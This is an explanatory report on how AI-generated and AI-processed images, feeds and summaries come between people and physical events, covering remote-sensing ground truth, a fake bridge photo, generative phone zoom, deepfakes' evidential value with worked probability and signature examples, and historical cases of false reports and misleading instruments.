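# Keeping physical ground truth available as AI mediates more of what people see

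## What physical ground truth is and where AI comes between people and events

Physical ground truth is what is or was true at a particular place and time, as people or instruments there observe or measure it. An engineer who stands under a bridge and looks at its piers is collecting ground truth. Someone who sees a picture of the bridge on a phone learns about it through a series of steps that may include a lens, an edit, a ranked feed and a written summary. Each step is a form of mediation because it comes between the event and the person who learns of it. Newspapers and telegraph offices mediated events long before computers existed. But generative AI, software that produces new images, sound or text from patterns in its training data, now has a part in nearly every step, and what it adds can look just like something a witness or sensor recorded.

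### The term in remote sensing

The technical sense of "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface through instruments on aircraft and satellites. These instruments measure how strongly the ground reflects or emits radiation at various wavelengths. Someone still has to find out which readings correspond to a field of corn. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, used the term for the measurements and observations that people collect about the type, size and condition of whatever the instrument senses.

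Hoffer's group at Purdue University flew cameras and scanners over the university's agronomy farm and tried to work out why two fields of the same crop could look different from the air. Anyone standing in the field could see or measure some causes, such as row width or insect damage. For others, such as planting date or seed variety, the researchers had to ask the farmer or agronomist, so ground truth included testimony even on a farm where agronomists kept detailed records of their plots.

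The timing of the visit also mattered. Row direction could be recorded later, but a delay of a day or two in observing soil moisture could cause serious errors in interpreting the images, and for water temperature a gap of two hours was critical. Hoffer also reported that the term "ground truth" had fallen into disfavour, partly because mistakes in collecting the data had sometimes made them false, and preferred the plainer "surface observations". Observations made on the spot are usually the best evidence available, but they can still be wrong.

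Satellite operators use the same comparison to check their instruments. When a sensor leaves the laboratory, scientists know how its output voltage relates to the light it receives, but ageing and radiation in orbit change that relationship, as a NASA scientist explained in E&E News' *BLM picks satellites over lithium on Nevada lands*. Because no technician can go up to fix the sensor, scientists compare its reading with the known light reflected from a place on the ground as the satellite passes over. Since 1993 NASA has used Railroad Valley in Nevada, a large, flat, bare dry lakebed of even colour, and in 2023 the US government closed 22,634 acres of it to other uses for 20 years. Reserving the land can conflict with other uses. Kovac (2026) reported in *The U.S. military needs tungsten* that a mining company wants to develop a large tungsten deposit there, about a third of which lies in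 the reserved land.

In machine learning, "ground truth" often means the labels attached to training examples, which may be just someone's judgement. The older, physical sense of the term is the useful one for checking reports of events.

### A bridge in Lancaster

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England, and a fake picture of major damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture at half past midnight and stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it (Misbar, 2025). The stoppage lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The rail minister's written answer, republished in Parallel Parliament's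 *Railways* (2025), called the picture AI-generated and said Network Rail had treated it like any other unsolicited and unconfirmed report.

The engineers went and looked at the bridge, so they did not have to decide whether the picture was authentic. The inspection caused 90 minutes of disruption. Checking in person works when the thing is nearby, still there, and open to inspection by someone with the authority to act. Most people who see a picture of a broken bridge have none of those advantages, and depend on all the people and systems that pass information from the bridge to them.

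Suppose a passer-by films an event such as a bridge collapse. AI can influence the footage before the camera has recorded anything. Camera Coach, a feature on Google's Pixel 10 phones, uses the company's Gemini models to suggest lighting and composition, according to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*. Such advice affects what is in the frame. The sensor then converts light into voltages and the voltages into numbers. Those numbers are the nearest thing in the chain to direct observation, meaning a record made at the scene that no model has filled in or rewritten. Few people ever see them, because the phone processes them first.

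### Detail that the sensor did not record

All digital cameras process what the sensor delivers, and for years phones have merged several frames to reduce noise. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, released in 2025, goes further when the user zooms beyond about 30x. Its longest lens magnifies 5x, so a 100x picture uses one-twentieth of the sensor's width and height, or one four-hundredth of its area. On a 48-megapixel sensor, that leaves about 120,000 pixels, too few for a sharp photograph.

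The phone fills in the missing detail with a diffusion model. Engineers train such a model by adding more and more noise to pictures and having it learn to reverse the process, as Android Authority explained. A diffusion model can generate a whole picture from pure noise, but on the Pixel it starts from the blurred crop and adds edges and textures that resemble those in its training images. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* says the feature, called Pro Zoom, combines captured data with generative AI "to extrapolate details that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture".

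The model can get an object's structure wrong as well as its texture, though samples from two reviewers can't show how often. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* (Pro Res Zoom is the feature's earlier name) compares the phone's picture of the moon with one taken through a telescope, which is ground-truthing on a small scale. Many of the phone's craters looked convincing but were not entirely accurate. Android Authority's 100x picture of a passenger jet, which it called the worst it had seen from the feature, had very thin wings and an engine that did not join the wing.

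Google does not apply the diffusion model to people, and recommends the feature for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks, which include bridges. If someone photographs a bridge pier from across the river at 100x and the picture shows a crack, the crack may be real or the model may have drawn it. The model may also have smoothed a real crack away. The finished picture does not show whether the model has done either. Anyone who means to use such a picture as evidence should keep the version without the generated detail or, better, move closer and take another picture. The zoom range is still growing. Boone and Rathi (2026) announced in *The Pixel 11 series* in August 2026 that the Pixel 11 Pro reaches 120x with Google's "latest imaging models".

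### Generation, feeds and summaries

Editing comes after the camera, but a person can now make an image at this stage without using a camera at all. An international AI safety assessment by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) lists photorealistic images among the things that general-purpose AI systems produce very well. Such images find an audience when real disasters happen. Two days after floods struck Nepal on 26 August 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Nepal Bridge Collapsing Into Floodwaters* (2026) attributed a clip of a falling bridge to AI, based on a detection tool's score and visible glitches. Another clip appeared in November, supposedly showing drone damage to the bridge between Russia and Crimea, and Lead Stories' *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) debunked it. The section "Checking a picture that carries no record" covers how well people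 and software spot such fakes.

The footage then enters a feed on a social network such as X, where the Nepal clip appeared. Machine-learning models choose and order what each user sees, largely by predicting what will hold that user's attention, so a spectacular fake can reach far more people than a dull photograph of an intact bridge. Feeds are now the most common route to online news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that, on average across 48 markets, 54% of survey respondents got news through social media and video networks and 51% through news organisations' own sites and apps. This was the first time the networks' share was higher.

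The next step between an event and the reader is the summary. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google switches off AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, for certain queries about breaking news and shows a row of original articles instead, but it keeps them for more contextual questions. Someone who searches for the bridge on the day it falls may therefore get reporters' articles, while someone who asks a month later why it fell may get a model's summary of them, including any errors the model introduced.

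The available figures for the use of AI in news measure different things. The most recent come from a nine-country survey that *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarised in November.

| What respondents reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Saw or used AI answers or summaries in search in the past week, on any subject | 57% | Simon |
| Used generative AI to get information in the past week | 38%, up from 24% in 2025 | Simon |
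| Saw a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week | 20% (nine countries) | Simon |
| Use AI for news | 9%, up from 6% (six countries) | Simon |
| Use AI chatbots for news weekly | 10%, up from 7% (global average) | Reuters Institute |
| Say AI is their main source of news | 1% (global average) | Reuters Institute |

The 57% includes people who looked up a recipe, so it does not measure news use. About one person in ten deliberately uses AI for news, but the share varies by country. Press Gazette gave 14% for South Korea, 6% for the United States and 4% for the United Kingdom. Exposure that people did not seek is larger, but it is harder to measure because the measurement depends on people noticing and remembering that a summary came from AI.

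The reader is at the end of the chain, and the way back towards the event is usually a link. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 9% of respondents said they use chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, which is a little under half of those users. Those who click through are more likely than people coming from search or social media to want to verify the news or learn about its source. But a third of chatbot news users ask the chatbot itself to assess how reliable a source is, which puts another model between them and the event.

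### Four questions about a picture

When people ask whether a picture is "real" they may mean any of four things:

1. Did a sensor capture this scene?
2. When and where?
3. Has anyone or anything altered it since?
4. Does it show what the caption claims?

Answering one of these questions seldom settles another. A ten-year-old flood photograph reposted as today's came from a sensor and may be unaltered, but its caption is false. The caption on a newspaper photograph can be true even though an editor cropped and brightened the picture. With the Pixel's 100x zoom, the first and third questions are hard to separate, because a sensor captured part of the picture and a model supplied the rest before the file existed.

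A claim can be true even if the picture used to support it is fake. The Nepal clip was generated, but the floods were real, and a bridge might well have fallen. In Lancaster, proof at half past midnight that the picture was fake would have removed the only reason to suspect damage, but it would not have shown that the bridge was sound after an earthquake, as the inspection could.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and timestamps

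Four cryptographic tools help with some of these questions, and a small example can show how they work. Suppose an engineer takes a picture of an undamaged pier, and it has only four pixels, with brightness values 12, 200, 45 and 7.

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. For a toy version, multiply each value by its position, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 33:

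1×12 + 2×200 + 3×45 + 4×7 = 575 = 17×33 + 14

The hash is 14. If somebody brightens the third pixel from 45 to 46, the sum becomes 578 and the hash becomes 17. This toy hash has only 33 possible values, so it is easy to change the image without changing the hash. For example, raising the first pixel by 33 gives 14 again. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

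A digital signature ties the hash to the holder of a secret key. Suppose the camera's secret key is 7 and its public key is 3, both used with the number 33. To sign the picture, the camera raises its hash, 14, to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 14⁷ is 105,413,504, the remainder is 20, and this is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 20 to the 3rd power, which gives 8,000, and divide by 33. The remainder is 14, which matches the picture's hash. The brightened copy has a hash of 17, so it fails the check.

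This is a small example of the RSA signature scheme. Anyone can split 33 into 3×11 and work out the secret key from that, which is why modern RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. But a longer key doesn't help if a thief copies the secret key out of the camera, because the thief can then sign any picture.

So far the checker knows only that the holder of some key signed the picture, not who that holder is. A certificate identifies the holder with a statement such as "this public key belongs to camera 417 from this manufacturer, valid until the end of 2027". An organisation that the checker already trusts signs the certificate with its own key, and the checker verifies that signature in the same way. Even if the organisation issues certificates carelessly, their signatures will still pass this check.

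The date needs separate proof, since a camera's owner can often change its clock. To get a trusted timestamp, the engineer sends the hash to an independent service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together, as in "14, received 4 December 2025, 01:10". The picture itself can stay private. The timestamp proves that the picture existed by 01:10 that day, but the picture could already have been a month old. Proving that it was taken after a certain moment requires something in the scene that nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number that the inspector's office has just read out over the phone.

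A signature answers the third question, but only for changes made after signing. If a phone signs a 100x picture after the diffusion model has run, the signature also covers the detail the model invented. A certificate can support an answer to the first question if the manufacturer puts the keys only in cameras and the cameras sign only what their sensors deliver. "Signing a photograph at the moment of capture" examines how far that holds. For the second question, a timestamp gives the latest possible date but no location. To answer the fourth question, about the caption, someone has to compare the picture with the place.

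## What a recording is worth as evidence when fakes are cheap

Most people who see a picture cannot check it against the place it shows, so they have to judge how far to believe it, partly by how easily someone could have faked it. For a long time, making a convincing fake video took a film studio's money and skill, so a video could settle many arguments about what had happened. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reported on a small group of philosophers who had begun to ask what follows when faking a video no longer takes that much money and skill. They were studying deepfakes, recordings in which machine-learning software typically makes a real person appear to do or say something they never did. Philosophers still disagree about how much harm to expect, and about what role recordings played in people's lives before deepfakes existed.

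### Recordings as a check on what people say

People learn about most public events through testimony, that is, from what others tell them. Rini (2020) argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that audio and video recordings serve as a backstop for testimony. Sometimes they correct it directly. In 1974 President Richard Nixon, who had denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, had to hand over a tape from his office on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied harassing a reporter but lost his job after she released a recording from her phone.

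Recordings can make people more careful about what they say even when nobody plays them, because anyone who describes a public event knows that a camera may have caught it. This gives even people who are not especially honest a reason to be careful. Rini thinks this pressure matters more than the dramatic corrections, and suspects that false testimony has declined since recording became common, but offers no measurements. The effect is limited to public events, since few people expect a camera to be running at home.

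A recording can correct a witness only if its own credibility does not rest on another witness. Rini gives the example of a painting of a ruined temple at Agrigento in Sicily, which looked wrong to someone who had been there. A photograph showed that the painting matched no real viewpoint, because the artist had rearranged the scene to improve the composition. A viewer of a painting relies on the painter's honesty and skill, much as a listener relies on a speaker's, while a viewer of a photograph relies mainly on the camera. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of this literature, quotes the philosopher Richard Moran, who argues that a photograph keeps all its value as a document even if the photographer declines to present it as a true record, whereas a sentence is a reason to believe something only because a speaker asserts it.

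Rini fears that deepfakes will reduce recordings to the level of paintings, which are only as trustworthy as the people who made them. This would happen through a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which someone dismisses an important recording as fake and nobody can show otherwise. If deepfakes had existed during Watergate, for example, Nixon could have said that software had imitated his voice. This would do damage even if nobody believed a fake, provided that people stopped treating any recording as conclusive and speakers noticed.

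Rini argues that fake video is a greater threat than altered photographs, which people have known about for decades without public life breaking down. Her reasons are that photographs have had video behind them as a check, that moving pictures grip people more than still ones, and that software can produce false videos in bulk and at short notice. The speed matters because people now look to recordings to settle disputes. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said that none of the cameras present had captured it. Reporters then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him grabbing her. The videos were convincing because nobody thought a newsroom could fake two matching videos overnight.

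### How far a clip should move a viewer

The philosopher Don Fallis made the worry more exact in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), using a definition from Brian Skyrms. On this definition, a signal carries the information that something is the case if the signal is more probable when it is the case than when it is not. The bigger the difference, the more information the signal carries. In Fallis's example, which Cavedon-Taylor's survey repeats, a hiker can recognize a venomous coral snake by its red, yellow and black stripes. But harmless king snakes have similar stripes, and the more king snakes there are, the less information the stripes carry. In the same way, a genuine video can lose value as evidence when other people make fakes, even though the video itself has not changed.

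An example with invented numbers shows how large the loss can be. A worker says a contractor ordered a crack in a bridge pier plastered over, and the contractor denies it. An inspector who knows them both gives the worker's story a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a clip turns up that shows the plastering.

If the story is true, the probability that somebody filmed it and that the clip comes out is 0.5. If the story is false, the probability that someone forges such a clip is 0.01. Dividing 0.5 by 0.01 gives a likelihood ratio of 50, meaning the clip is 50 times more probable if the story is true than if it is false. The inspector multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 50 to get 50 to 4, a probability of 50/54, or about 93%.

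If forgery becomes easy enough that a false clip appears with probability 0.2, the likelihood ratio drops to 2.5, the odds become 2.5 to 4, and the inspector's probability for the story ends at about 38%. The same file that was enough to act on before would now leave the story less likely than not. With these numbers, a clip no longer raises the story's probability above 50% once the chance of a forgery reaches 0.125.

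A second clip helps if it comes from someone with no connection to the first. Two independent clips have a combined ratio of 6.25 and raise the inspector's confidence to 61%, and three raise it to 80%. But if one person with the right software could have made all three, the extra clips add little or nothing. These figures illustrate Rini's point about the two Lewandowski videos, that when forgery is easy, each recording is worth less as evidence and it is harder to tell whether recordings are independent.

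### Whether recordings ever stood on their own

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that recordings never let people learn about events without relying on other people. A viewer of a news photograph depends on whoever designed the camera, processed the image and chose to publish it, just as someone reading a thermometer depends on those who made and maintained it. Following the philosophers Sanford Goldberg and Dominic Lopes, Habgood-Coote attributes the reliability of recordings to social practices with rules. In this account, news photographs deserve trust because manipulation is unprofessional and editors punish it.

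The history supports much of this. Retouching and fabrication were common in the nineteenth century, and "Past failures of reports, instruments and pictures" describes some cases. Newspapers improved because the profession changed. By the late 1890s American reporters had built an identity around facts, and "fake" had gone from a neutral word for a technique to an insult. Press photographers later used it against colleagues who manipulated their pictures. So a practice full of fakes can recover, and Habgood-Coote proposes similar pressure now, such as making "deepfake" a term of criticism and removing the financial incentive for deepfake pornography.

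Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes reduce the value of recordings as evidence by degree, whereas Rini predicts a change in kind. The bridge example suggests that this difference matters less than it sounds, because a fall from 93% to 38% is only a change in degree but still decides whether the clip settles the dispute. Fallis's account doesn't depend on video ever having been a form of direct perception, so Habgood-Coote's criticism of Rini mostly doesn't apply to it.

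Habgood-Coote has a better point about where the 0.2 comes from. Software makes forgery possible, but the number of forgeries depends on how many people choose to make them, who passes them on, and what happens to those who are caught. Norms can lower that number, but it is doubtful that they can lower it enough, because people who post anonymously don't have an editor or a job to lose, as newspaper photographers did. Part of the 2023 argument is also out of date. It described most deepfakes as "superbly janky" and stressed the large image sets, skill and computing power they needed. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes convincing images, audio and video made at scale and at negligible cost per item.

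Habgood-Coote also raises a milder possibility in a footnote. Perhaps no single source has to be the foundation, and people can check different sources of testimony against one another. If so, it need not be a disaster if video becomes no better than testimony as evidence. The calculation with three clips works this way, and so would comparing a clip, a delivery note for plaster and a second worker's account. But each has to come from someone who could not easily have arranged the others.

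### Signed and unsigned clips

One response is to have cameras sign recordings digitally, which separates some of the genuine ones from the rest. The section "Signing a photograph at the moment of capture" covers how people have defeated these signatures. A signature's value to the inspector depends on how often genuine clips carry a valid one and how often forgeries do. Suppose that 10% of genuine clips have one, and that 0.5% of forgeries do too, because someone has stolen a key or pointed a signing camera at a screen. The table gives the calculation for this case and for one in which 90% of genuine clips are signed.

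| What the inspector receives | Probability if the story is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any clip, forgery rare | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 93% |
| Any clip, forgery cheap | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Signed clip, 10% of genuine clips signed | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | 93% |
| Unsigned clip, 10% of genuine clips signed | 0.45 | 0.199 | 2.3 | 36% |
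| Signed clip, 90% of genuine clips signed | 0.45 | 0.001 | 450 | 99% |
| Unsigned clip, 90% of genuine clips signed | 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.25 | 6% |

While few cameras sign their recordings, a signature restores a clip's old value as evidence, and unsigned clips lose little of theirs. The inspector's belief after seeing an unsigned clip falls only from 38% to 36%. Once nearly all honest cameras sign, a missing signature becomes evidence of forgery, and an unsigned clip lowers the inspector's belief from 20% to 6%. The worker would then have done better to show no clip, which would have left the inspector's belief at about 14%.

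*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the same inference and treats the lower credibility of unsigned recordings as "a price on not signing". This may be a useful incentive for camera makers and newsrooms, but the worker with an old phone never chose to leave out a signature. Rini notes that smartphone videos have let people whom the public tended to disbelieve prove what happened to them, as with police violence against Black people in the United States. Ferrara likewise warns that heavier demands for verification fall hardest on those without verified identities, specialised tools or legal help. An inspector can correct some of this by examining the phone. If the phone could not have signed anything, the missing signature is not evidence either way, and the clip goes back to about 38%. Few people scrolling a feed will make the effort to check.

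The table also depends heavily on the assumption that only 0.5% of forgeries carry valid signatures. If a careless certificate issuer let that share rise to 20%, with 10% of genuine clips signed, a signed clip would raise the inspector's estimate only to 24%, barely above the starting point. This is one way to read Wilde's (2025) argument in *Pyrite or Panic?* that the improvements worth making are in institutional backstops rather than digital ones. Tech Policy Press' *In post authenticity AI age knowledge institutions matter more than ever* argues similarly that provenance systems are only as credible as the institutions that validate them and the public's trust in those institutions. In the bridge example, the signature is useful evidence because some organisation keeps forgers from getting keys and the inspector has reason to believe that it does.

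Still, the choice between institutions and technology is less sharp than Wilde's phrase suggests. A reputable institution has to reach people through the same feeds as its impostors, and a signature is one way to show that a recording is its own. Many people also distrust institutions, which weakens them as a backstop, and a broadcaster's signature will not do much to persuade someone who thinks the broadcaster lies.

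### What has happened so far

Five years after Rini's paper, Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, did not find that deepfakes had damaged elections, though they had plainly harmed individuals, above all women whose faces people had put into pornography. An analysis of attempts to sway voters in ten countries during 2023 found little effect on results. Fakes could already deceive people in 2019, when an imitated voice persuaded an employee of a British energy company to transfer $243,000, so pessimists could not explain the small effect by saying that fakes were still too crude. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, had also argued that a visual fake's technical quality does not by itself determine how believable it is.

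Cavedon-Taylor's explanation is that politics in many democracies is already so full of spin and lies that one more source of falsehood makes little difference. If politics became more truthful and voters more trusting, deepfakes would have more influence on them, so the existence of deepfakes is one reason against such a reform, though other reasons may outweigh it. The odds support this, since an inspector who still assumes that forgeries are rare will be 93% sure of a false story after seeing a forged clip, while one who assumes they are common will be only 38% sure. But this only holds if people have to trust all clips to the same degree. If signatures or reliable publishers let them trust some recordings more than others, voters can trust those more without being easier to fool with the rest.

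Forged recordings have seldom changed an election result, but this is weaker evidence against Rini than it seems. Rini's main concern was that genuine recordings would stop working as evidence. That could happen even in a campaign without a successful deepfake, if candidates learn to call real recordings fake. Testing this concern requires studying whether such denials help them.

Once people know that fakes are easy to make, someone caught by true evidence can benefit by calling it false. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in 2019. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments that measured it among 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made insensitive or embarrassing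 remarks. All five experiments used written reports, but in two, some participants saw the video instead.

In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In the other, the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. At the end, the researchers told them that the politicians had not really made these statements.

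Politicians gained support by falsely calling written reports about them misinformation. Pooled across experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and the appeal to supporters by 0.21. In political psychology, 0.1 counts as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the report and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who read a false claim of misinformation. Even voters from the opposing party became somewhat less opposed. In the remaining experiment, the appeal to uncertainty worked better than an apology and at least as well as a plain denial. A fact-check could eliminate the gain in support.

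The lie mostly failed against video, with no significant effect in three of the four tests. The exception was the appeal to supporters in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues could not tell why that result differed from the one in 2021. The 2022 test came just after an election, when party feeling ran higher, and used a different pool of participants. More participants had also heard of deepfakes by then; 22% had not in the first study, compared with only 8% in the later one.

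Most of the experiments showed no clear change in whether people believed the scandal was true. The last one used a more direct question, whether the politician had said the words, and belief in the written report fell from 44% with no response to 36% and 35% with the two claims. So the denial seems to have persuaded some people, while others may have welcomed a reason to stay loyal. Trust in the media did not fall in any of the experiments, but it had little room to fall, since only 23 to 33% of those who saw no claim of misinformation said they trusted the media.

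This is partly good news for Rini's argument. In 2021 and 2022, politicians' denials were still far less effective against video than against text. But those experiments date from before convincing AI video became cheap, and the one exception is the most recent test. They also used clips of about ten seconds and a single denial, without a wider campaign to support it, so we can't safely assume that the video result still holds in 2026.

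Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army spread the story that Hmedti, leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that all footage of him alive was fake or AI-generated. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), well-known politicians endorsed the story, although deepfake detection did not support it. In a 2025 survey by the Sudanese outlet Beam Reports, 378 respondents had seen a later video of Hmedti. Of these, 52.6% believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

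The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the doubt came from talk of AI. Rumours of a lookalike and a twin were also circulating, and a third of the 557 people who answered a question about their feelings said that news of the death had made them happy. Still, nearly half of those who saw genuine video of Hmedti, a famous man, were not convinced that he was alive. This doubt benefited his enemies, so people other than the person shown in a recording can gain by calling it fake.

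Such doubts may burden courts. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers the International Criminal Court, where a commander faced with a video of an unlawful order could say that someone had cloned the audio. The claim can have procedural value without convincing the judges. Presumably the prosecution must then spend time and call expert witnesses to prove what it could once have taken for granted. The section "Confirming people and testimony in person" covers the rules of evidence.

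### Whether to discount everything digital

Ferrara calls this kind of burden an "epistemic tax" on everyone who has to establish what happened. It also falls on people checking much smaller matters than war crimes. Reporting from 2025 described a rise in AI-generated receipts in expense claims, with plausible logos, itemised purchases and signs of wear, so an accounts department can no longer tell much from a glance. *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, a philosopher's piece on Justice Everywhere, describes being fooled by utterly banal fakes and finding out by chance. The philosopher had expected the first convincing fake to be something momentous, such as a forged speech by a world leader. One person's experience doesn't show how common such fakes are, but it is some evidence that people bother to forge small things.

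Ferrara concludes from this that as synthetic media spreads, societies "may rationally discount digital evidence altogether", which is the paradox in the paper's title. The odds support discounting digital evidence, but not ignoring it entirely. A clip is worthless only when it is as likely to appear if the story is false as if it is true, which in the bridge example would mean a 0.5 probability of forgery. At 0.2 the clip still has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and an inspector who ignored it would put the probability that the story is true at 20% when the evidence supports 38%. If signed clips are also available, ignoring everything digital means discarding evidence that would justify 93%.

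How much a viewer should distrust a recording also depends on the claim it supports. Many people have a motive to forge a clip that could sink a candidate the week before an election, and forgery may be so likely that a viewer can learn almost nothing from it. Few people have a motive to forge a neighbour's video of a blocked drain, so it warrants less suspicion. But someone with a phone and ten seconds to spare, who cannot tell these situations apart or check a signature, may do best to treat every recording with the same suspicion. Ferrara's prediction could therefore come true of the public, even though uniform suspicion would be a mistake for an institution that has the means to look closer.

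Ferrara recommends adding signed records first to the recordings where authenticity matters most, such as official announcements, election information and evidence for courts. Ferrara also recommends that institutions move from trusting things that look authentic to trusting procedures that others can audit. Signs that the tax is rising would include more reliance on authenticated channels, slower corrections, more staff time spent on checking, and more strategic denials in prominent events, according to Ferrara. Neither the American experiments nor the Sudanese survey counts denials over time, so they can't show whether strategic denials are becoming more common.

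The inspector at the bridge can also chip off the plaster. Suppose the probability of finding a crack under fresh plaster is 0.9 if the worker's story is true and 0.02 if it is false. Better video software would not change either probability. The likelihood ratio is 45, so finding the crack would raise the inspector's confidence in the story from 38% to about 97%, or from 6% to about 74% if the clip is unsigned in a world of signing cameras.

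## Past failures of reports, instruments and pictures

An inspector who suspects a crack behind plaster can chip the plaster off and look. People who rely on a report, a gauge or a picture often make no such check. Even before software could generate pictures or text, some records stayed wrong for years. Each of the six cases in the table shows a different type of failure.

| Case | Type of failure | How long the error lasted | What exposed it |
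|---|---|---|---|
| China's harvest reports | Rewarded misreporting | About three years | Visits to villages |
| Valve lamp at Three Mile Island | A display of commands instead of states | 2 hours 22 minutes | A fresh look at other instruments |
| Antarctic ozone readings | Automatic filtering | 19 months from measurement to publication | An instrument on the ground |
| Bodies at Timişoara | A misdescribed scene | About a month | The condition of the bodies |
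| Xerox scanners | Plausible substitution | Eight years | Comparison with the paper original |
| Post Office accounts | A presumption in favour of the machine | About 20 years | Error logs and witnesses in court |

### China's harvest reports, 1958 to 1960

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to make China a communist industrial power within a few years. Leaders in Beijing decided how much grain to take for the cities and for export based on harvest figures that villages sent up through communes, counties and provinces. In December the party's central committee reported a harvest of 375 million metric tons, twice the 185 million of 1957. According to Alexander's *The Great Famine*, the leadership as a whole believed this figure. Official statistics later put the 1958 harvest at about 200 million tons.

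During the Great Leap Forward, officials who reported huge harvests won praise, while those who reported ordinary ones risked their jobs or worse. The Association for Asian Studies describes a push towards impossible goals that led to widespread fraud and intimidation. Fourie, in *What was the Great Leap Forward?*, writes that the distortion happened at almost every level of the bureaucracy, so no single official had to tell an enormous lie. Suppose four levels each add 20%. Beijing then receives a report of 207 tons for a real harvest of 100. If the state takes 30% of the reported figure, it removes 62 tons and leaves the village with 38, instead of the 70 it would have kept under an honest report.

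This is rewarded misreporting, in which the people who supply the figures gain by falsifying them. It is hard for their superiors to correct because the reports all agree. Someone has to visit the fields and granaries, and even that can fail if the hosts know who is coming. In some places officials had farmers move ripe rice plants from many fields into one, so that visitors saw what looked like a record crop.

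The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, toured villages in Hunan province in late 1958 and came away doubting the figures. He criticised the campaign in a letter to Mao the following July. Mao dismissed him, and the purge that followed made honest reporting even more dangerous. The leadership fully faced what had happened only in 1961, after President Liu Shaoqi had spent weeks in Hunan listening to villagers. By then the false reports had shaped policy for about three years.

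*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives evidence that the false reports were not the only cause of the famine, which killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people. On average, the countryside kept enough food to avoid a severe famine if everyone had shared it equally. Death rates were higher in areas that produced more food per person, but only in the famine years. Meng and colleagues attribute this to rules that took a larger share from productive areas and could not adjust to the current year's harvest. Under such rules, a government with accurate harvest figures could still have starved people if it did not change the quotas.

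### The lamp at Three Mile Island, 1979

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at a nuclear plant on Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. John Kemeny, who led the presidential commission on the accident, called the initial fault "extremely small and unimportant" in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979). Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.

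A lamp in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed. The President's Commission found that the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. It was not connected to anything that measured the valve's position. The company had installed the lamp to improve safety after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but it contributed to the next accident.

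In this type of failure, an instrument shows the command sent to the equipment instead of the equipment's actual state. The two usually match because valves usually respond to commands, so operators can go for years without learning which one a lamp shows. The difference matters only when the equipment fails, which is when operators most need to know its actual state.

Other instruments gave better evidence. BTW Media lists a drain pipe that was hotter than normal, rising radiation in the reactor building, water collecting in its sump and falling pressure in the cooling system. But a valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the operators were used to a hot drain pipe. No instrument measured the water level over the core itself. The operators saw a high level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and concluded that the system held too much water. They cut back the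 emergency pumps, although the core was losing water.

Accurate lamps do not help if nobody notices them. Two lamps correctly showed that valves were closed on the emergency water lines to the steam generators, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. A yellow maintenance tag covered one lamp, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

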